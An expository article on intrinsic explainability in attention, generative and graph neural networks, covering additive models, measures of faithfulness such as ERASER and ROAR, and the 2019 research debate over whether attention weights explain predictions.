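# Intrinsic explainability in attention, generative and graph neural networks

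## What does it mean for a neural network to explain itself?

A neural network is a program that turns an input (a sentence, a chest X-ray, a loan application) into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers that fix this arithmetic are its parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. As the network runs, each layer produces a list of temporary numbers, called the hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but a person reading the printout could answer hardly any of the questions they would want to ask, such as why one applicant got the loan and her neighbour didn't.

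Explanations of a neural network's output can be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the network is trained. LIME, a popular method of this kind, makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. An intrinsic explanation is a part of the network that helps compute the output and that a person can read. A self-explaining network is designed to supply an intrinsic explanation with every output.

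The distinction goes back at least to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which separates transparency (how does the model work?) from post-hoc explanation (what else can we learn from the model?), though the line between them isn't absolute in its account. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal criterion, counting a readable part as intrinsic if it lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. This criterion concerns only the part's position, so a part can meet it and still mean something other than what its label suggests.

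*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to distinguish a second pair of terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. If engineers train a second program on explanations that people wrote, and use it to add a paragraph of reasons to each prediction, the reasons will sound right but may have no connection to how the prediction was made. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

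Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. So neither users' success nor their opinion of an explanation establishes that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg hold self-explaining networks to the same standard, arguing that the claim that a network is "inherently interpretable" has to be checked. They also prefer to measure faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail, since almost any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

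### Three designs

Attention is a weighted average. For each element of the input, say each word of a sentence, the network holds a list of numbers vᵢ, and it combines them as

c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where the attention weights α are never negative and add up to 1. A film site that trusts some critics more than others does the same thing. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on scores of 9, 4 and 5, the film gets 7.6, and it is obvious whose opinion counted. The difference is that the network computes fresh weights for every input. If "cold" gets most of the weight in "the soup was cold", it is tempting to conclude that this word produced the negative verdict.

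A generative model produces data instead of judging it. In the designs that matter here it starts from a short list of latent variables z and passes them through a network called the decoder, g:

x = g(z)

In a video game's character editor, the player sets sliders for age, jaw width and hair, and the software draws a face. The slider positions are the explanation of the face. In a trained model, however, the equivalent sliders have no names, and someone has to find out what each one does. Designers can instead use a concept bottleneck, which forces the computation through a layer of quantities that people named beforehand.

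A graph neural network works on things joined by links: atoms and bonds, or people and friendships. Each node v has a hidden state hᵥ, and in each round the network updates it from the states of the node's neighbours:

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, sum of M(hᵤ) over all neighbours u)

M and U are small learned functions. M computes the messages passed between neighbouring nodes, and U uses them to update each node's representation. After one round, each node has information from its immediate neighbours. After three rounds, it has information from nodes up to three edges away, but it is hard to trace which node that information came from. A self-explaining graph network selects or weights part of the graph, makes its prediction from that part, and outputs it as the explanation, called the explanatory subgraph. For a molecule, this might be one ring of atoms.

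### When the explanation is the computation

There is one family of models for which the gap between explanation and computation closes completely. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave each input feature a small neural network of its own and added up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β is a constant baseline and each f receives only one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses three features and a baseline of zero. For one applicant, it lists contributions of +1.2 from credit history, −0.5 from number of accounts and −0.3 from instalment debt. These add up to a score of 0.4, which the logistic function converts into a 60% chance of repayment. Without the debt term, the score would be 0.7, or a 67% chance. The applicant could work this out from the list without running the model again.

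The list represents the model completely, because it is the model's last step and each entry is a curve that fits on a page. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the curves an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. They also shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data, so striking out the debt term means treating this applicant's debt as having the average effect.

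Real models of this kind can be even smaller. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a score card for the risk of rearrest within three years of release. An algorithm chose its five items, which concern age and prior arrests. Each item is worth plus or minus one point, so a judge could check the total by hand. A total of −1 corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, and a total of 4 to 95.3%.

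Most neural networks owe their power to depth, and depth spoils this arrangement in more than one place.

Additive models are interpretable only if their features are, as Agarwal and colleagues concede in a footnote. If the lender now feeds whole documents into a deep network that reduces them to three quantities labelled "history", "stability" and "debt", the addition is as exact as before, but "stability" is whatever that network computed and may well contain the applicant's postcode. The problem is common. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, observe that many self-explaining image models assign credit to a small set of features extracted by an earlier network, then rely on approximation to trace that credit to pixels.

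A different problem arises when the sum feeds into a deep network, and a single extra unit is enough to show it. Suppose the unit outputs zero for any total below 1, and the excess above 1 otherwise. Our applicant's total of 0.4 gives zero. Removing any one of the three contributions changes the total to −0.8, 0.9 or 0.7, so the output is still zero. Removing both negative contributions raises the total to 1.2 and the output to 0.2. The printed list still correctly lists the inputs to the final unit, but it no longer gives each reason's effect on the outcome, because that effect depends on the other reasons.

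The weights can also hide a deep computation. Ji and colleagues write a large class of self-explaining networks, which includes attention, as a sum of features, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ(x). A further network computes each coefficient from the entire input x, so two applicants with identical debts can receive different contributions for debt, which cannot happen in an additive model. Ji and colleagues warn that, without further constraints, such coefficients can pick up spurious correlations or depend on combinations of features. One early remedy, the "self-explaining neural network" of 2018, pushes each coefficient during training towards the rate at which the output changes when its feature changes slightly.

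### Other ways of building it in

Explainable designs are not limited to attention, generative models and graph networks, and specialists divide the field somewhat differently. Gao and colleagues sort the designs for language models into five families. Functional transparency covers models whose arithmetic is readable, of which additive models are the oldest. Concept alignment ties internal quantities to human concepts, mostly through concept bottlenecks. Representational decomposability keeps different factors of meaning in separate parts of the hidden state. Explicit modularization splits the network into modules and uses a router to select which ones handle a given input. Latent sparsity induction trains an otherwise ordinary network with most of its connections or activations switched off, in the hope that what remains is simple enough to trace.

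Generative models with named concepts fall under concept alignment. Gao and colleagues count them as intrinsic even when they have a residual channel, which lets information reach the output without passing through the named concepts, though they regard this as giving up part of the explanation for better performance. Attention is not a separate family, but it is part of the Backpack language model, which stores several fixed "sense vectors" for each word and adds them up using non-negative attention weights. This makes attention behave as much like the lender's list as possible. Gao and colleagues say the likely drawback is that meanings that interact in more complicated ways than addition may not fit.

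None of the five families includes graph networks, because the survey is about language. Ji and colleagues cover images, text, graphs and reinforcement learning, and they classify both attention and the extraction of substructures as attribution, because both divide credit among parts of the input. Their classification seems more useful than the five families for understanding what attention and explanatory subgraphs have in common.

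### Rudin's case and the usual reply

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for building explainability into a network instead of using LIME and similar post-hoc methods, which work on any network. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would make the original redundant. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

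The bigger difficulty is that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can accurately imitate one that never does. Whether COMPAS treats people fairly is a separate question. Other explanations leave out too much. Rudin shows a heat map of the image regions that supported the label "Siberian husky" next to one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

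*The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* points out that post-hoc explainers systematically disagree when applied to the same model and the same cases, and calls for intrinsically interpretable networks instead.

Rudin also argues that people usually lose no accuracy by choosing an interpretable model. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the model and then repair the data brought significant gains. Her general argument is that finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and that if this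 set is large, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or show how to find it. Rudin grants that the search can be computationally hard and require expert knowledge of the domain.

The usual reply is that interpretability is a constraint, and constraints may reduce accuracy. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) formalizes this by treating the demand for interpretability as a restriction of learning to a smaller set of models. Accuracy need not fall if that set contains a good enough predictor, but it does fall if every good predictor lies outside it. Whether interpretability reduces accuracy therefore depends on the task.

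Evidence is mixed on whether interpretable models are less accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the claim that they generally lose no accuracy, even in computer vision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models are competitive on spreadsheet-like data but weaker where the outcome depends on many features acting together. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black-box model reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, and a perfect score is 1.

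That last work also offers some defence of post-hoc methods. It turns the explanations into predictors and finds that little accuracy is lost on its datasets. It also reports that reading LIME's results from the obvious place in the output reversed every explanation, an error the researchers caught during development. This illustrates Rudin's earlier warning that a black box with an explainer leaves people with two models to debug.

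Her argument about faithfulness has held up better than the idea that interpretability requires no loss of accuracy. Her case is strongest for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Raw text and pixels have no such columns, so a deep network has to produce the readable quantities, which raises the same difficulty as the lender's "stability" score.

### Five conditions

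If being on the path isn't enough, what would be? Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed an answer in August 2026. They work at Guide Labs, which built the language model Steerling-8B to meet these conditions, so the definition comes from a party with an interest in it. It is nonetheless the most explicit one around. It requires the training procedure to produce models that satisfy five conditions:

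1. Nativeness. The quantities in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. Agreement. The explanation predicts what an intervention will do before anyone tries it. If removing a word or changing a concept moves the output score by Δ, and the explanation alone implies a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance ξ.
3. Validity. The interventions are of a kind that training prepared the model for. Blanking out a word proves little if the model never met a blank in training, since its reaction may only reflect the strangeness of the input.
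4. Interpretation. The human description of each quantity is accurate.
5. Coverage. The named quantities account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the model reports the rest openly as a residual.

Madsen and colleagues call the first three causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. The distinction is useful because a model can have one without the other. Suppose a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. Its stated contribution to the output may be exactly right, and changing it may have exactly the predicted effect, but the label still misleads readers. This is called leakage, which means that an explanation variable carries information its label doesn't cover.

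The lender's three-term model does well by this standard. Its terms are the computation, removing one changes the score by exactly the predicted amount, and they cover everything except the baseline. However, "number of accounts" may not accurately describe the data in that column. Most post-hoc methods do worse. A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in the hidden state, shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it, so it fails agreement. The reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer also fails agreement, because ordinary training doesn't tie that text to the hidden computation.

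Whether a model meets the definition depends on the chosen kind of explanation, the set of interventions and two thresholds. If a developer sets ζ low enough, a model can pass even when most of its prediction comes from the residual. Madsen and colleagues offer a guarantee for specified questions and explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable, down to every neuron or attention head. In Steerling-8B, for example, the final score for each candidate word is exactly the sum of contributions from concepts and a residual. But these are derived from a hidden state produced by a deep transformer, and the five conditions don't require anyone to understand how the transformer computes it.

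## How can one tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because explanations are needed when no one knows which parts of an input a network relies on. Researchers usually test it by changing the part of the input that the explanation identifies as important, running the network again and comparing the outputs. The same test can be applied to attention weights, explanatory subgraphs and post-hoc methods such as LIME, because it requires only a ranking or selection of the input's parts.

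### Keeping the explanation and removing it

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the standard version for text. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets, including film reviews, clinical trial reports and claims to fact-check, in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. It comes with two scores for faithfulness. Let m(x) be the probability that the network gives to its own predicted answer on the full text x, and let r be the words in the explanation:

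sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 that a film review is negative. It gives 0.85 when it receives only the highlighted words, and 0.40 when it receives everything else. The sufficiency gap is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A good explanation has a small gap and a large comprehensiveness, so a lower "sufficiency" score means a more sufficient explanation. Either score can fall below zero if removing words raises the probability.

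Highlighting the whole review would give a gap of zero and leave nothing behind, so the length of the explanation has to be controlled. DeYoung and colleagues either cut off each ranking at the average length of the passages that people marked, or average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random rankings for comparison. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random rankings, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.187 for LIME. On the fact-checking data, attention scored 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random rankings.

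Researchers who work on graphs use the same pair of measures under different names. Fidelity-plus (Fid+) is the change in output after deleting the explanatory subgraph, and should be large. Fidelity-minus (Fid−) is the change after deleting everything else, and should be small. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that several newer scores differ mainly in how they alter the graph. RFid+ and RFid− delete edges at random instead of removing a whole part. Suf keeps the explanation and replaces the rest of the graph with the corresponding part of a different graph.

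The kind of disturbance matters. If a network classifies molecules by which atoms they contain, a score that deletes only bonds won't detect this. When Azzolin and colleagues tried several scores on explanations they knew to be unfaithful, some rejected almost none of them. Their own extension sufficiency test (EST) keeps the explanation, puts back various pieces of the remaining graph, and records the largest change in output. In symbols, with R the explanation, G the full graph and d a measure of the difference between two outputs:

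EST = the largest d(output on G, output on G′) over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

Trying every such G′ would take too long, so in practice one samples a fixed number of them. A large value suggests that something outside the explanation matters.

Redundancy is a problem for any test that removes parts of the input. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "a waste of money", and either is enough for the model to predict a negative review, deleting one of them doesn't change the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the same problem for graphs. If either motif A or motif B is enough to determine the class, and a graph contains both, removing one leaves the prediction unchanged and makes the removed motif look irrelevant.

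Sufficiency has a different weakness, because a fragment can be sufficient even when the network never used its words as evidence. For example, a network may output "negative" by default and change its output only when it detects praise. Almost any fragment without praise would then be sufficient.

### Fragments unlike anything in training

A more general objection to these scores, which also motivates the validity condition, is that a network trained only on complete reviews may react to the gaps themselves rather than to what is missing.

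Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this effect can be very large. Their image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on the ImageNet photo collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived in the remaining tenth of the pixels. A researcher who saw only the original classifier's drop in accuracy might have concluded that a random ranking of the pixels was an excellent explanation.

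Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute the explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels, say 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, five times over to average out luck.
4. Measure accuracy on the damaged test images, and repeat for other percentages.

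A ranking of pixels by importance is better the faster accuracy falls when the top-ranked pixels are removed, compared with removing pixels at random. Three widely used gradient methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, did no better than random rankings and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy gradient maps, did far better.

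Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one whose explanation they are testing, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. However, retraining measures how much information the data contain, and the original network may not have used all of it.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple counterexample to ROAR. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the correct label is the first flip. Depending on the network, the explanation marks either the first flip or the second as important. When it marks the second, ROAR removes that flip, and the retrained network can still read the label from the first. A fixed explanation that always marks the first flip contains no information about any network, yet it gets a better ROAR score because ROAR then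 removes the first flip every time.

In a revised version of the work, presented at a 2026 workshop, Song and colleagues tested real images, blurring the explanation maps before running ROAR. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the differences were small. They attribute the improvement to the shape of the removed regions. With 90% of each bird photograph removed, a retrained network reached 62% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% when they formed one random rectangle. This casts some doubt on the earlier success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, because Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

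### Training a network to expect gaps

Instead of retraining a network after removal, one can prepare it for removal in advance. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) do this in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* with RoBERTa, a language model first trained to fill in words that had been masked, or replaced by a special blank. Such training usually masks only 12% or 15% of a text, whereas a removal test may mask all of it. A model is also likely to lose its ability to handle the blank when it is adapted to a new task. So during adaptation, the researchers leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a randomly chosen share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each of the others.

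The test then runs on the finished network without retraining it. It masks the most important 10% of the words, recomputes the importance of the remaining words, masks the next 10%, and continues until every word is masked. Recomputing accounts for redundancy. For example, once "dreadful" is masked, "a waste of money" should move up the ranking. An explanation counts as faithful if the network performs worse than it does under random masking. On 16 datasets, methods that mask words generally did better than gradient methods.

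Random masking still differs from masking guided by an explanation, since a random mask will rarely remove every emotional word and leave the rest. Madsen and colleagues therefore compare the network's internal activity on the two kinds of text, using a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs. They point out that such a test can fail to find a difference but can never prove that an input is familiar.

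Masked training also doesn't guarantee that a faithful explanation exists. The test does take little enough computation that one can search directly for the ranking of words with the best score, and Madsen and colleagues therefore describe the network as "indirectly inherently explainable". This seems a little generous, because once a search has used the score as its target, the score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is right. The score also depends on one definition of importance, that a word is important if removing it makes performance worse, and Madsen and colleagues recognize that there are others.

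Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, applies the same idea on a larger scale. It is trained mainly to reconstruct texts in which anywhere from none to all of the words are masked. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, the model's developer, claim that this training makes missing words a familiar input by design. The difference between random and targeted masks presumably matters here too.

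All of this requires the cooperation of whoever trains the network. An outside auditor may have to use altered inputs without knowing whether the network was prepared for them. Azzolin and colleagues accept that someone without access to the model or the data distribution can't tell whether an altered graph changed the output because it was strange or because it lacked something the network relied on. They let EST raise false alarms in such cases because they consider missing an unfaithful explanation worse.

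### Agreement and planted answers

One test that doesn't involve removing the explanation is to calculate each word's importance by two methods and see whether the results correlate. The theory is that two unfaithful methods would be unlikely to match by accident. Much of the early argument about attention relied on such comparisons. Chaszczewicz relays the objection that the test assumes one of the two measures is nearly ideal. If the measures disagree, at least one is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

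Agreement between measures can be just as misleading. In the lender's network with the extra unit, removing any single reason leaves the output at zero, so a leave-one-out test gives every reason an importance of zero. A gradient gives the same result, because tiny changes to the reasons don't affect the output. But removing both negative reasons together does change the output.

Another approach is to test explanations on a dataset built so that the features determining the correct class are known. GNNExplainer, which introduced a post-hoc method for graphs, attached small house-shaped motifs to random graphs, let the motifs determine the correct classes, and checked whether the method found them. However, the network may solve the task in an unintended way, such as recognizing the house from two of its walls or predicting "house" unless it finds something else. A faithful explanation would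 then leave out some or all of the house, and the test would count this as a mistake.

Results on planted answers may also fail to carry over to real data. Chaszczewicz describes one comparison of graph explainers in which a method called SubgraphX was consistently best, and another, on ten real datasets, that favoured simple gradients. The second study also included a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but when the researchers tried it on a new dataset, the best method was one that the tree didn't recommend for any purpose.

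A more modest test is to break the network and see whether the explanation changes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the parameters of image classifiers and also trained networks on random labels. Only two of the explanation methods they tested fully passed, and the others produced maps that looked much the same as before. The test can expose a bad method, but Chaszczewicz cautions that the result still depends on the combination of method, network and task.

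### Convincing but unfaithful

Despite these difficulties, it is still unsafe to judge an explanation by whether it looks right. On ERASER's clinical trial reports, attention matched the passages people had marked far better than LIME did (0.506 against 0.014, out of 1), but attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, no better than random. The network was poor at this task, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

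*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) provides a clearer case. The researchers trained networks to classify one party's attitude to another as positive, neutral or negative in sentences, many of them from news reports. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with an additional objective that pulled its attention weights towards the words annotators had marked as expressing the attitude. The additional objective raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7%.

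Crowd workers then compared the two sets of attention weights about 700 times. They preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%, and the rest were draws.

To measure faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and noted which replacement reduced the network's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to reach that word. With the trained attention that workers had preferred, it took an average of 16.98 words, more than with a random order. The words ranked above the influential one held 68.8% of the total attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random order.

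The placeholder's unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this result, because 6% of the words were replaced with it during training. Replacing one word at a time could still miss words that matter only in combination.

The same training did work on another dataset, about whether one thing helps or harms another. There the number of words to check fell from 8.46 to 2.02 when the prediction was correct. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations caused the difference. The marked passages in this dataset averaged fewer than two words, while those in the first were more than twice as long and included words the network didn't need. In both datasets the training brought attention closer to what people found reasonable, so a person looking only at the highlighted words could not have known that attention had become faithful in only one of them.

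## Do attention weights show why a network made its prediction?

Four groups of researchers tested in 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's predictions, and at first sight their answers contradict one another. Most of their experiments used a recurrent network with one layer of attention. Transformers have since replaced this design for most language tasks. However, it is easier to see what the weights can show in the older design because it is small enough to write out in full.

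### From words to a prediction

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. At word t it computes a hidden state hₜ from that word and the previous state, so hₜ can hold information about any word read so far. The networks in this dispute were mostly bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what information it keeps or discards. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions, so each word's state can contain information from the whole text.

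Attention then turns the states into a prediction in four steps:

1. Score each state: sₜ = v · tanh(W hₜ + b), where v, W and b are learned parameters.
2. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function: αₜ = exp(sₜ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)). Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. Average the states: c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ.
4. Classify the average: p = σ(θ · c), where θ is learned and σ is the logistic function.

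A heat map of attention shows only the weights from step 2, but the prediction also depends on the states they multiply. Suppose p is the probability that a review is negative, θ is (2, −1), and two words have almost the same state: (1.00, 0.50) for "the" and (0.98, 0.52) for "dreadful". With a weight of 0.9 on "dreadful" and 0.1 on "the", the average is (0.982, 0.518) and p is 81%. Swapping the weights gives (0.998, 0.502) and 82%. The two heat maps highlight different words, but the predictions are almost the same. If the state for "the" were (−1.00, 0.50) and the state for "dreadful" were (1.00, 0.50), the same swap would take p from 75% to 11%.

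Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, derive the general rule. Multiplying the average by θ gives

θ · c = α₁(θ · h₁) + … + αₙ(θ · hₙ)

so the final score is a weighted average of the scores that the states would get one at a time. If those scores are all alike, any set of weights leads to the same prediction. On a task of telling world news from business news, the average state in their ordinary network, taken alone, already gave a probability of 0.887.

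States become alike because a recurrent network passes information along the sentence, so "dreadful" can affect the state for "the". *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema et al., 2020) measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. It equals 1 when all the states point the same way. The example above exaggerates the similarity, but conicity in ordinary LSTMs still ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the paper's datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions.

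### Correlation and shuffling

Jain and Wallace (2019) started the dispute with *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained networks on film reviews, tweets, news, hospital discharge summaries, question answering and natural language inference, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention were a faithful explanation, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction.

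In their first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on roughly two pairs in three. For classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. Replacing the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the IMDb figure to about 0.65. This suggests that the correlation is low because the LSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied.

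Gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other more than either did with attention. But Jain and Wallace don't treat either as ground truth, and concede that a long tail of irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's τ. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided the statistic for this reason and used Pearson correlation, which gives more influence to large values. For an ordinary LSTM, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDb, but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews. Part of the disagreement between attention and gradients may therefore concern words that score low on both.

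In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For a review that called a film a waste of time, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The output was still 0.01 with alternative weights concentrated on "was", and shuffling changed it by a median of 0.006.

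For many texts, the search found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as the measure allows. The main exception was the diagnosis of diabetes from discharge summaries. A few words are strong evidence for that diagnosis, and when the network had placed its attention weights on them, moving the weights to other words changed the prediction.

### Erasing the states with the highest weights

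Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test. They ignored the link between states and words and tested only whether the attention weights rank the states by importance. They set a state's weight to zero and rescaled the others to add up to 1 again, because otherwise the average would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

Their tasks had five or ten possible answers, and some of the networks attended to whole sentences instead of words. On questions from Yahoo Answers, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted topic in only 9.2% of cases, even though the average text has about six sentences. In 1.3% of cases, erasing a random sentence changed the prediction while erasing the top one did not. The top sentence is therefore usually more influential than a random one, but erasing it rarely changes the prediction.

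Redundancy probably explains some of this. Serrano and Smith therefore erased states in order, from the highest attention weight down, until the decision changed. They compared this with other orders, including one that ranked states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. So erasing states in order of attention often removed more of them than was necessary to change the decision.

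The kind of encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed after fewer erasures with a convolutional encoder, where each state depends only on nearby words, than with a recurrent one. They changed after far fewer still with no encoder, and in that case attention did about as well as gradients or better. But leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy. In networks that attend directly to words, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.3% on Yahoo Answers and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon reviews.

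### Could a real network produce the alternative weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these separately for each text, after detaching the weights from the parameters that normally compute them. For an average IMDb review, the search can adjust 179 weights and has to preserve only one output, so its success is unsurprising. That success doesn't show that any trained network would produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

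Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. They trained the same networks with all weights fixed at equal values and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the network finds. On the world and business news task, the networks scored 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned weights. The gap was wider on the diabetes task, at 0.706 against 0.775. They dropped both news tasks from their later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

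Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Attention changed little from one network to another on short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but it varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the very different alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising.

They then trained a second network, called an adversary, to match the first network's predictions while making its attention weights differ from the first network's. On IMDb, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, close to the original's 0.902, with clearly different attention weights. Entire networks can therefore learn alternative weights, but for a given change in the predictions, these differed less from the original weights than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time.

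The remaining test used fixed attention weights in a simpler model that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
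| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with equal weights on every task. The adversary's weights worked much less well than the LSTM's, except on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something meaningful about which words matter. That seems right, but this test, like ROAR, doesn't show whether the original network needed that information. The adversary provides some evidence that it didn't, because it scored 0.905 on IMDb even though its weights were a poor guide for the simple model.

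### One text or two

All of these rebuttal tests used tasks with a single text. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) argued that the dispute came largely from this choice. With one text, the network computes each weight from that text alone, and attention acts as a gate that strengthens some states and weakens others. With two texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it, the weights on the premise also depend on the hypothesis.

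Vashishth and colleagues compared the two kinds of task by training networks with equal attention weights. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points from 90.7% on IMDb film reviews, but by 41.8 points from 75.7% on SNLI, a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs. Shuffling the attention weights of a trained network reduced performance far more on question answering and translation than on film reviews.

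Vashishth and colleagues then asked people to judge whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. After shuffling, the film-review network was right even though its top words were judged irrelevant in 74.5% of cases. For question answering, this happened in 14.5% of cases. They conclude that attention reflects the reasoning behind the output in tasks with two texts.

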